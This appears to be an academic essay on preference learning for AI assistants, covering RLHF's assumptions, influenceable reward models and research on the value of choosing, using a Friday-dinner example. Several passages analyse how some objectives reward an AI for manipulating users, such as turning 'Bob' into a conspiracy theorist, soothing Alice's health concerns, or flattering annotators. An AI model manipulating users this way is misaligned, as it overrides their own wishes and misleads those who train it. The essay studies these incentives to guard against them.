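Participants watched a delivery vehicle on a grid. It lost one point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. They then compared pairs of short paths. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from the goal. On one path, it moves three steps away from the goal and collects two coins. On the other, it moves three steps straight toward the goal and collects none. A person could compare these by the points earned along each path (partial return) or by how many points each path loses compared with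 the best possible play (regret).

| | Coin path | Direct path | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points so far | −1 | −3 | Coin path |
| Points given up | 4 | 0 | Direct path |

The same values lead to opposite answers depending on whether participants judge by regret or by points so far. If they judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they are comparing points so far, it will learn that driving away from the goal is good. Most work on RLHF makes the same assumption, although people in this task tended to judge by regret when left to themselves.

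The researchers tried three ways to make people's answers fit one measure or the other more closely. In one experiment, with about 40 people in each group, they showed the relevant number next to each path. This clearly worked for both measures, but it is only a demonstration, because a developer who could calculate those numbers would already know what people value.

In another experiment, people learned to calculate either partial return or regret, with ten people in each group. Each group's answers again shifted toward the measure it had learned, but the algorithm learned better values only from the regret group. When people trained in one game and then judged paths in a different one, only training in partial return changed their answers significantly.

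The simplest method was to reword the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The first rewording shifted answers slightly toward partial return, while the second had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to encourage a different measure unintentionally shifted answers significantly toward regret. Each group had only nine or ten people, so these results are tentative.

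Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could say that they had not changed people's values, because they had taught everyone the point system beforehand. No one can teach a user such a system for choosing dinner. Asking "Which restaurant is the better decision?" might make the user express an existing preference more clearly, or it might make them think about their budget and form a new preference. In either case, an assistant that trained its users to answer the way its formula expects would predict their answers better.

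### When a weak preference is enough

Defenders of current methods can reply that preferences don't have to be firm to be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept a version of this argument. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, they have a weak preference that a developer can measure and can reasonably train on. The Bradley-Terry formula is designed for such cases.

Weak preferences are easier to identify from repeated choices. If someone chooses A over B 70% of the time, a single choice misidentifies their favorite 30% of the time, but the majority of nine independent choices does so only about 10% of the time. In RLHF, however, developers often collect just one judgment for each pair of responses.

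*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of how stable such single judgments are. Participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to their personal information and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated some of the comparisons. They again preferred 74% of the answers they had first called much better, and 59% of those they had called slightly better. The researchers therefore used only the strong preferences to train and test their model.

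They may have thrown away useful information. If we ignore ties and assume that all the slight preferences were equally uncertain, we would expect 59% agreement from people who pick their usual favorite about 71% of the time. But the retest included only 29 slight preferences, too few to rule out that people were choosing at random.

The defenders' reply fails if a steady percentage reflects something other than the options. Suppose a user always taps whichever restaurant is at the top of the screen, and the app puts A there on 75% of Fridays. The log looks just like that of a user who prefers A 75% of the time. If the app put B at the top instead, the first user would switch to B, but the second mostly would not. Someone with a non-attitude poses a similar problem, because nine random answers will always produce a majority for one side.

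A weak preference is usable when the person chose for themselves, the conditions resemble those in which the assistant will act, and any errors are as likely to favor one option as the other. A record of 60 free choices of A and 40 of B can meet these conditions, while the log with 90 orders from A cannot. Even with the better record, an assistant that correctly learns that the user leans toward A will order all 100 dinners from A instead of 60 if it always picks the option with the higher score.

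## Which preferences count when the assistant influences them

Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. Under premise 1 of the argument, an aligned assistant does what the user prefers. But Alice has had conflicting preferences, and premise 1 doesn't settle which one counts.

Alice's case is harder to judge if the assistant helped change her mind. Suppose the developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied with her assistant, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

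Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) introduced Alice in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They asked which preferences an AI system should serve when its own actions can change them, and built a mathematical model to compare the possible answers.

### A user whose evaluations can change

Researchers often describe a learning system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores what happened. Carroll and colleagues added a user whose evaluations can change, and called the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process.

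| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| s | State of the world | Both restaurants are open |
| θ | The user's state of mind | The user craves spicy food |
| a | The assistant's action | It suggests restaurant A |
| T(s′, θ′ \| s, θ, a) | Probability of each next state of the world and of the user's mind | The suggestion makes the user likelier to want A |
| R_θ(s, a, s′) | Score that a user in state of mind θ gives to what happened | 8 out of 10 |

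The state of mind θ covers anything that affects how the user evaluates events, including beliefs and emotions. The assistant can change both the world and the user's state of mind, because its action appears in T. R_θ can score any event, so a user in one state of mind can judge what happens to them in another. For example, Alice can say today what she thinks of a burger she will want next month.

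Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy (a plan for what to do in every circumstance) is best under every reward function the user could come to have. Alice's situation is normatively ambiguous, so somebody has to decide which of her evaluations to use.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the simplest example, an AI system can either show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his original view. Bob scores the two actions very differently depending on his state of mind.

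| | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original view | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Each Bob also applies his scores to times when he would think differently. The original Bob wants the system to leave him alone even if he became a conspiracy theorist.

It may seem fair to score each moment by what Bob thinks at that moment, since he is the one living through it. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward objective:

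U = Σ_t R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories at every step, the first step scores −100 because he still has his original view, and each later step scores +100. The total over H steps is 100(H − 2), compared with 10H for leaving him alone.

| Number of steps | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
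| 10 | 800 | 100 |

When the system plans for three or more steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist against his wishes. Carroll and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for a broad class of cases in which the user has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after entering the second. If the changed user gives higher scores in the long run than the original user ever would, real-time reward favors changing the user once the horizon, the number of steps the system plans for, is long enough. This is because the gain continues indefinitely and eventually outweighs the one-time loss from making the change. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning have a similar objective, since they usually count a click as a reward at the moment the user clicks.

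Shorter horizons remove some of these incentives and create others. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes users trust the site less, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

A defender of real-time reward could accept the result and argue that perhaps the system benefited Bob the conspiracy theorist, if he really does get that much out of the content. This defense assumes that 100 points from one Bob are worth as much as 100 points from the other, and that a life should be judged by adding up its moments. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Each Bob also has a reason to exaggerate his score. The original Bob could protect himself by claiming that conspiracy theories are worth −10,000 to him, and the other Bob could raise his own score in response.

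### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing whose evaluation counts. In the table, Bob starts with his original view.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What happens to Bob | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each step | System influences him | Rewards making users easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | System influences him | Ignores everything the user thought earlier |
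| Initial reward | The user's at the start | System leaves him alone | Can lock in old views, and can still favor influence |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have had without the system | System leaves him alone | Gives up on improving those views, and can still favor harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each step, but the system may not alter how the user's views develop | System leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |
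| Myopic reward | The user's now, looking one step ahead | System leaves him alone | Makes systems less capable, and still favors clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One that the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers | Somebody has to decide which one is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the user's | System leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward is even more permissive than real-time reward. The system can show Bob conspiracy theories for a single step and earn 100 points, because the reward is based on his changed preferences. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to RLHF, in which annotators judge a response after reading it. A chatbot can score well by persuading or flattering the annotator.

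Initial reward gives a system nothing to gain from changing evaluations it will never use, but it causes what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep him one. If he changed his mind by chance, the system would change it back. Retraining the system from time to time might not help, because a locked-in Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

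Optimizing for initial reward can also lead people to abandon the preferences that reward is based on. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry makes him unhappy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, and once he does, he hates it. His original ambition still determines the scores, so the assistant keeps encouraging him to be a poet even though he is miserable.

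ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. UD stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that every version of the user find the system's policy π at least as good as a policy of doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

Here EU_θ is the total score that a user in state of mind θ would expect to give, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system must pick one for which no alternative would be better for one version of the user without being worse for another, which is why the name includes "Pareto". The rule permits influence, such as teaching someone a language, as long as neither the earlier nor the later self would have preferred that the system do nothing. For Bob, only inaction passes, because his original self objects to everything else.

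Caution suits Bob's case but looks less attractive in another case with identical numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to work out, which she scores at −100 while tired and at 100 once she has energy. ParetoUD does not nudge her, though many people who want the system to leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana. No rule that looks only at the scores can treat the two cases differently, because they are mathematically the same.

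### The undecided user at five o'clock

This model gives every state of mind a complete set of scores, so the two Bobs each have an opinion about everything the system might do, even though they disagree. But if premise 2 is right about Friday dinner, the user at five o'clock has no opinion on restaurant A versus restaurant B for the model to include.

To test how much this matters, suppose the user would give the following scores out of 10.

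| State of mind | Assistant orders from A | Assistant orders from B | Assistant lets the user choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided, at five o'clock | ? | ? | ? |
| After eating A's food | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| After eating B's food | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Under final reward, ordering from either restaurant scores 8 and letting the user choose scores 7, so the assistant should order without asking. But the two restaurants tie, so the scores don't determine which one it should pick. The user will agree afterward that it picked well in either case. Initial reward can't rank any of the three options, because the row it depends on is empty.

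Under ParetoUD, the assistant should leave the choice to the user, even with the empty row. Neither order passes, because a user who has eaten B's food would rather have chosen for themselves than had A (7 compared with 6), and a user who has eaten A's food would rather have chosen for themselves than had B.

If the user is very hungry, the empty row determines whether the assistant may order. Suppose both later versions of the user would score the delay involved in choosing at only 5. Both versions would then approve of either order. If the undecided user's lack of an opinion counts as no objection, the assistant may order from either restaurant. If every version has to approve, it may order from neither, although the user would be happier with either dinner than with waiting.

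Filling the row with equal scores would misdescribe the user, because lacking a ranking is different from being indifferent. Suppose A adds a free drink to every order. That should make an indifferent user prefer A, but a user who hasn't yet weighed A's spicier food against B's faster delivery may still want to think about it.

Carroll and colleagues could reply that they define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would report about the person's current evaluations. An assistant that asked the user at five o'clock would get some answer, so the row never has to be empty, even if the user had no answer stored in memory. But research on preference reversals suggests that different methods would give different answers for the same user. Asking also prompts the user to deliberate, so the answer might describe a user who is no longer undecided.

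A better fix would be to represent the undecided user by every set of scores they might reach if left to think. Under ParetoUD, each of these possible users would have a veto, so the assistant could order from A only if none of them would rather have waited and chosen. That seems about right for the hungry user. The assistant wouldn't have to invent a ranking at five o'clock, but it would have to forecast which rankings the user might reach.

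Adding an undecided state to the model also helps separate the claims about what ten Fridays of automatic orders do to the user. By Carroll and colleagues' definition, a system influences someone if the person's states of mind develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. If the user would have settled on A or B by six but stays undecided because the food is already coming, that counts as influence, even though no existing preference changed. It also counts if the orders lead the user to like A more. If the orders only distort the log, they don't influence the user in this sense, because the user's state of mind develops as it would have anyway.

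"Doing nothing" is hard to define. If an assistant has ordered a user's dinner automatically for a year and then does nothing one Friday, the user ends up hungry and annoyed, so almost any order would look better by comparison. ParetoUD avoids this problem because it is meant to compare the assistant with a world in which the assistant doesn't exist, but nobody can observe how this user's tastes would have developed in that world. Developers could estimate those tastes from similar people who never had the assistant.

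### Judging how preferences develop

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept much of this model but think the search for a safe objective has led to excessive caution. Inaction always passes the test of unambiguous desirability because the test compares it with itself, and in realistic settings little else may pass. They argue that AI systems will influence people's preferences whatever developers do, so developers should judge how those preferences change over time as well as whether a system satisfies them.

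Their starting point is close to premise 2. They hold that people construct preferences through interaction, and that preferences change over time and come in layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and general values. When Alice asks for fast food, a short-term want conflicts with her goal of better health, and a system that looks only at her latest request will miss the conflict.

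Kanwal and Tran write the model as

(x_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) ~ P(· | x_t, θ_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)

where x is the state of the world, θ the person's preferences and a the system's action. Unlike Carroll and colleagues, they give the person's beliefs a separate symbol, b. They also add m for the way the system presents information and options, which designers control. The system tries to improve the person's well-being as best it can estimate it, but only within five constraints. The right-hand column applies them to the Friday user.

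| Constraint | What it requires | Friday dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The system doesn't create too much conflict between layers | It doesn't tempt a user who is saving money with expensive meals |
| Reflective endorsement | The person has few regrets at the end of the period | After ten weeks, the user looks back and approves |
| Bounded influence | Preferences don't move too far or too fast from where they would have been | The user's taste for A doesn't grow too much |
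| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect preferences don't get worse | The user doesn't come to believe they chose A themselves |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is, the more it keeps the person's options open | It shows both menus |

Separating beliefs from preferences makes it possible to treat Bob and Diana differently. Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist by acquiring false beliefs, which violates epistemic integrity, whereas Diana can go from tired to energetic without believing anything false. Reflective endorsement would not have protected Bob, because it relies on the person's view at the end of the period and so has the same weakness as final reward. Bounded influence would not distinguish the two cases, because Bob's and Diana's preferences change by the same amount.

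Much influence involves no falsehood, however. A suggestion can sway the user just by bringing A's real advantages to mind first, and only a limit on the amount of influence would restrict that. Kanwal and Tran's limit has two parts:

Σ_t Δ_θ(t) ≤ B and Δ_θ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t

Δ_θ(t) is the distance at time t between the person's expected preferences with the system and what they would have been under a baseline policy. The sum of these distances must stay within a budget B, and no single distance may exceed δ_max.

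Suppose that after months of suggestions, the user would choose A unaided on 70% of Fridays, up from 55%. Kanwal and Tran allow researchers to measure distance by comparing what people would choose, so the distance could be 0.15 every Friday. Twenty Fridays would use 3.0 of the budget and forty would use 6.0, even if the user's taste stopped changing long ago. A lasting change therefore eventually exceeds any fixed budget, even if the user is glad of it, as with learning to like vegetables.

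Kanwal and Tran present their mathematics as a sketch. They leave open the budget, the measure of distance and the baseline, and say that each choice involves value judgments. They also acknowledge that comparing a system against no intervention suits manipulation better than cases such as addiction, where leaving a person's preferences alone could do harm. A developer could use their approach to identify what to measure and justify, but not yet to decide whether ten orders from A are too many.

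### The standard of a good assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the more radical argument that developers should stop treating a user's preferences as the target of alignment and instead build systems that meet the standards of the role they fill. For a general-purpose assistant, that means behaving as a good assistant would.

They start with where preferences come from, and suggest modeling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by separate standards, decides how to weigh those standards against each other, and then acts. At five o'clock, the Friday user may have completed only the first stage. An assistant aligned only with the final ranking would lack the reasons behind it, which it needs when the choice is new.

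Some gaps in a person's preferences remain however long they think. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may find neither option better and yet not consider them equally good. A reward function can't represent this because it gives each option a single number, so either one option scores higher or the two tie. Formats that assign each option a range of scores, or a separate score for each value, such as security or freedom, can leave the options unranked.

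If a user changes their mind after learning a relevant fact, the assistant can try to serve the better-informed preference. But some people's preferences drift, or change when they take up a new way of life, and neither the old preference nor the new one is better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences alone can't determine what the assistant should do in these cases.

They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the user make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better. It respects the user's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets them change without manipulating them. It also considers other people's interests. Such an assistant might remind Alice why she asked for its help, but it wouldn't try to soothe away her concern for her health.

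Developers may already be doing something similar without describing it that way. The annotators who train chatbots usually judge whether a response is helpful or harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this differs from saying what the annotators would like for themselves, so their "preferences" are evidence about a standard.

This account has trouble with everyday choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that matching preferences is appropriate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, because people are usually willing to trade quality against cost there, and ordering dinner seems to be such a task. They could answer that people may be willing to make a trade-off without having made it, and that an assistant in charge of someone's meals, calendar and messages for years is no longer doing a narrow task. Even so, their case is much stronger for emigration than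 for ordering dinner.

A more general problem is that people disagree about what a good assistant does. One user may enjoy a surprise dinner that another finds presumptuous. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the standard for society to negotiate, and they propose training assistants on people's judgments of ideal assistance. But those judgments are also answers to questions, and Ghafouri and colleagues' study of annotators suggests that some people would make them up on the spot. Premise 2 therefore applies to these judgments too.

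### The case for preferences

If an AI system doesn't aim to satisfy a user's preferences, somebody else has to decide what is good for the user. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) acknowledges that economists protect pluralism by relying on people's preferences instead of judging how people should live. But it argues that satisfying a preference an AI system induced is not the same as helping someone flourish. An AI delegate could keep pursuing a person's stated goal while gradually reducing the person's ability to revise it.

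Defenders of preferences can answer this without giving up their view, because people also have preferences about influence itself. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and he also doesn't want to be made to enjoy them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls such wishes meta-preferences. Its example is that many people don't want to be trapped in a filter bubble, and it argues that a system can learn and respect this wish too. Users should also be able to inspect what the system has learned about them, overrule it or start again.

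In the survey behind *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that pushes a position and tries to influence users. Some of them wanted it to "leave the decision to the human". The figure comes from categorizing what people said they wanted, so the other 82% did not necessarily welcome influence.

On this view, the systems that changed Alice and Bob failed to satisfy an important preference, and premise 1 leads to the right conclusion once it covers every kind of preference. This is a strong reply. Carroll and colleagues concede that their model expresses meta-preferences only indirectly, and they suggest letting users score changes in their own state of mind.

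But adding one more score would not be enough. Suppose Bob assigns an extra penalty of 1,000 points to being turned into a conspiracy theorist. Under real-time reward, this protects him over periods of up to 13 steps. Over 14 steps, showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns 200 points even after the penalty, while doing nothing earns 140, so the system should influence him. A meta-preference has to be a limit that the system may not trade against later satisfaction.

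The defender must then say whether the user's earlier or later limit on influence applies, because Bob the conspiracy theorist has a meta-preference too. He wants the system to keep showing him the content even if he stops believing in it. If the earlier limit always applies, users are again locked into their earlier preferences, and a person who starts out with a harmful prejudice can tell the system to protect it. If the later limit applies, a system can remove the limit by first changing the user's mind about influence.

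The defender's best option may be to give priority to limits that users set before the system could influence them, and to let users reconsider those limits when the system isn't trying to persuade them. Alice's original request would then stand until she had thought it over away from an assistant with a stake in the answer. The Friday user could easily state a rule such as "suggest whatever you like, but let me order" without ranking A and B. But the user would need to have a view about suggestions, and many people may form one only when an app prompts them.

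Protecting earlier preferences has drawbacks when people change for reasons unrelated to the assistant. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that values also shift through cultural drift, between generations and after abrupt changes in people's environment. It argues that personalized assistants fail to account for such changes when they aim to satisfy the preferences they currently infer. This is a reason to favor assistants that keep up with their users. In Bob's case, however, a quick update would only confirm the change the system had caused.

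Developers would therefore need to know why a preference changed, but they rarely collect the data to find out. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) criticizes alignment methods for treating people's feedback as static and recommends following the same people over time. For meta-preferences, researchers could ask new users and a comparable group who never use the assistant how much influence they want it to have, then ask both groups again after six months. If both groups relaxed their limits equally, the assistant probably wasn't the cause. If only its users did, their new limits would be weak evidence that they had wanted its influence all along.

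## Whether doing what the user would have chosen is enough

Suppose the assistant orders dinner from restaurant A at five o'clock, and the user would have chosen A after thinking about it at six. A defender of the assistant can say that the user got the right dinner and was spared the trouble of choosing. Anyone who objects has to explain what the user lost.

### What choosing might add

One explanation is that choosing has value beyond getting the chosen thing. The argument goes as follows.

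1. People who choose for themselves can settle what they stand for, become answerable for the result and exercise their judgment.
2. Nobody else can do this for them, even by predicting the choice correctly.
3. An assistant that acts first gives the user the outcome without the choosing.

Therefore, where those things matter, the user loses something even when the assistant is right.

The second step is too strong about answerability. If a user picks a restaurant for six friends and the food is bad, the friends will blame the user. If the assistant picked it, they can still blame the user for relying on an assistant, but not for misjudging the restaurant. The user keeps some of the responsibility, as a manager does when an employee makes a mistake.

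The claim about judgment is more plausible for many choices over time than for a single dinner. *Autonomy by design* (2025) divides autonomy within an area of life into the ability to make informed judgments there and the capacity to form one's own values. Someone who never chooses gets little practice at either. An article from the University at Buffalo (2026) applies a similar idea to shopping, where people express judgment even through mundane purchases, as when they deliberately buy fair-trade goods. It adds that people enjoy looking forward to what they have chosen, sometimes more than they enjoy the thing itself.

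Neither point rules out acting on predicted preferences. A shopper can tell an assistant to buy only fair-trade coffee, which expresses the same value once instead of every week. And a user who learns at five past five that noodles are coming can still look forward to them until they arrive.

### Hard choices

The philosopher Ruth Chang has done the most to develop the idea that choosing settles what a person stands for. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she argues that some choices are hard even for people who know everything relevant, because neither option is better, nor are they equally good.

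Suppose someone could become a physician (M) or a philosopher (P) and, after long thought, finds neither career better. If the careers were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice. So let M⁺ be the career in medicine with an extra $500 a year. Equality would imply

M⁺ ≻ M ~ P, and therefore M⁺ ≻ P

But few people torn between medicine and philosophy would choose medicine just because it came with an extra $500. If medicine with the $500 is better than medicine without it, but not better than philosophy, then medicine and philosophy were not equal to begin with. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, discuss what such cases mean for robots and defend Chang's view that the options are still comparable.

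Philosophers disagree about why the small improvement doesn't decide such cases. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, lists four explanations. The person may not know enough about the careers, "better" may be too vague to settle the case, or the values may be impossible to compare. The last, Chang's, is that the careers are on a par, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. They offer different kinds of value, but are close enough in overall value that neither is better.

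If the person just doesn't know which career is better, a well-informed assistant could solve the problem by finding out, but if Chang is right, there is nothing further to find out. The person can drift, taking one option without standing behind it, or can commit. In committing to medicine, they might decide to be someone who takes responsibility for other people's health, which gives them a reason to choose medicine that they did not have before. Chang says in the interview *How to think rationally* that people can "endow that option with value it didn't have before".

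This creates a problem when an assistant correctly predicts that a user would choose medicine and enrolls them in medical school. Medicine would have become the better option for the user only through their commitment to it. Because the assistant acted before the user committed, the user is enrolled without the reason that commitment would have given them to choose medicine.

Chang argues that committing to an option can create a reason for it only after the other reasons have failed to settle the choice, so nobody can make a plainly worse job better by committing to it. This is Chang's answer to critics who may suspect that people could justify any choice they liked just by committing to it.

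The point that commitment can come later is harder to answer. Many people end up in a career without really choosing it and commit to it afterwards, and the user could do the same in medical school. Since the prediction was right, this would also be the career they would have picked. But by then the other option would be gone, and someone else would have decided when to close the question. How much this matters depends largely on how easily they can still leave.

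Hard choices are difficult to recognize from past behavior. In Villiger's example, someone who finds tennis and soccer on a par and commits to tennis will choose tennis again next time, just like someone who preferred it all along. Someone who drifts instead of committing may switch back and forth, just like someone who is indifferent. An assistant that learns from either record will miss that the options were on a par and that the person could commit to one. Villiger suggests that AI systems could look for choices in which the values differ in kind, neither dominates, and the data fit several explanations equally well.

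However, choosing Friday dinner has all three features. Spicy food and fast delivery are different kinds of value, neither always wins, and a record of 35 orders from A and 15 from B has many possible explanations. Yet hardly anyone needs to decide what they stand for to order dinner. A system that looked for hard choices would also need to know which ones the user cares about settling. For the others, Villiger accepts that a person who would rather not choose can use an AI system as a coin toss.

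### Paying to choose

Economists have tried to measure how much people value choosing for its own sake. This is difficult because people usually also want to avoid the risk that someone else will get the decision wrong.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated the value of making a decision from the value of its outcome. In their task, one participant could keep or hand over the right to run a project that also affected another person's earnings. They found the point at which each participant was willing to give up the right, then asked how much the possible payoffs from keeping it and from giving it up were worth as plain lotteries. Most participants had given up the right only when doing so led to a lottery they valued more, so they valued the right itself. But the right included power over another person's earnings, and some participants may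 have valued that power more than their own autonomy.

Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, removed the other person's earnings from the problem. Each of their 1,422 participants first made ten choices between two lotteries. One stayed fixed while the top prize in the other changed, until the researchers could estimate when the participant valued the two equally. Participants then said how much they would pay to pick between those two lotteries themselves instead of having someone else pick. If U is the value of either lottery, d the value of choosing and p the price of choosing, then

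Value of choosing oneself = U + d − p

Value of letting someone else choose = U

A participant should keep the choice whenever p is less than d. The other person could not pick an option that was worse for the participant, so this comes close to the question of whether anything is wrong when the assistant predicts correctly.

| | Share of participants | Average payment, as a share of the lottery's expected value |
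|---|---|---|
| Paid to choose | 53.8% | 14% |
| Would pay nothing either way | 19.1% | – |
| Paid to have someone else choose | 27.1% | 9% |

In *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, Freundt and Herz found that many people in nine countries value choosing for its own sake, but that countries differ starkly. On average, participants valued choosing at only about 5% of what was at stake, and more than a quarter would pay to avoid choosing.

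The premium fell by about half when the alternative was a coin toss rather than another person's decision, though 46.7% of participants would still pay to choose. People apparently pay partly to avoid having another person decide for them. An anticipatory assistant falls somewhere between a person and a coin toss, since it is not a person but does act on a view of what the user is like.

These are choices between lotteries, which reveal little about what a person stands for. If Chang is right, the value of choosing should be much greater for careers, but this kind of experiment could hardly measure it, because the researchers would have to adjust one career until it was exactly as good as another. The small-improvement test suggests that no such point exists.

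### Handing decisions to AI

People who won't let an AI system decide for them don't necessarily distrust AI. In two experiments on hiring and forecasting, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, offered participants an AI delegate and a human one. Participants underused both, even after learning that the delegates outperformed them, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. A general wish to decide for oneself would explain this better than a dislike of algorithms.

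People may prefer to keep control of a decision even when delegating it would earn them more. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade colored chips in groups of three, with help from an AI model that bargained better than people do. As an adviser it proposed trades, as a coach it commented on the player's own proposals, and as a delegate it traded on the player's behalf. Players liked the adviser best (44%, compared with 19% for the delegate), but groups earned significantly more only when they had access to the delegate. Players often changed or ignored the adviser's proposals and so lost much of the benefit.

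The chips had fixed values, so a player who overruled the model was usually making a mistake. A user who overrules a dinner suggestion has no comparable score to judge that choice by. The delegate's goal was also to earn the most, rather than to do what the player would have done.

The difference between those two aims seems to matter to people. TWI's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* summarizes an experiment with lotteries in which most people were happy to delegate to an algorithm that picked the highest expected value. Noticeably fewer delegated to one that tried to choose as they would, based on their earlier choices, so matching the user's own choice was not what made a delegate attractive. Dissatisfaction with the algorithms' picks was not the main reason fewer people delegated to the second one. They may have doubted that a program could know their taste, or seen little point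 in a delegate that would only do what they would do anyway.

Outside the laboratory, how much people want AI to do for them depends on the task. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 Americans who had used AI how much of various tasks they would want AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). The average was 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less of it, which fits the idea that doing something oneself can have value. However, this association was much weaker than the one between trust and the amount of automation people wanted.

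Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do the work while they keep control. One participant wanted an assistant to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". But only 8.8% of the usable written answers explicitly asked for approval or a final say. Many of the other participants may have assumed the AI would ask them, or may not have thought about it, because the survey asked how the AI should perform the task.

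### The case for not asking

Defenders of anticipation can point out that deliberating takes effort. In *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control*, Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025) gave 674 people a series of small investment decisions. For each decision, participants could pay 25 cents to have their own choice carried out or accept a stranger's choice for free. The stranger, called Pat, usually chose what most people chose.

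| Situation when deciding whether to let Pat choose | Let Pat choose |
|---|---|
| Had already chosen, and that choice would stand | 31% |
| Had already chosen, but would have to choose again | 46% |
| Had not yet considered the options | 55% |

Participants in every group knew equally little about Pat's choices, so the prospect of having to think made many of them give up control. Saving time doesn't seem to be the main reason, because people who had to choose again spent about as long on the whole study as those whose choice stood. Participants also still cared about the outcome. In a related experiment, the share who let Pat choose fell by 17 percentage points when Pat was someone who made unusual choices.

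Many choices also matter too little to be worth the effort. Examining every film in a streaming library before picking one would use up the evening, and Villiger points out that it is rational to stop searching once the likely gain no longer justifies the time and effort. If an assistant correctly predicts what a user would choose for dinner, the user gains nothing by deliberating, apart from whatever they get out of choosing. The 27.1% of participants who paid to avoid choosing would be better off not having to choose. Someone who no longer has to think about dinner, detergent and delivery slots may also have more attention for the decisions that express who they are.

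People have long authorized others to act for them. Executives let secretaries decline meetings, and investors let fund managers pick shares. Delegating like this is a way of choosing, and it would be useless if the helper had to ask every time. A wish not to be asked is itself a preference, and an assistant that insists on asking for the user's own good ignores it.

This is a good defense of assistants that act within limits their users have set. It doesn't cover an assistant that infers, from other people's habits or from the user's silence, that the user would rather not be asked. Dykstra and colleagues' results also suggest that the wish not to be asked can be a constructed preference. Similar people are far more likely to hand over a decision before considering it than after settling on an answer. An app that asks "Shall I take care of dinner from now on?" while the user is busy will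 get more agreement than one that asks after the user has picked a restaurant, and it isn't obvious which answer should count.

### Patients who cannot choose

Doctors face a version of this problem when a patient is unconscious or too confused to decide. Relatives are then supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler found that such surrogates predicted patients' wishes correctly only 68% of the time.

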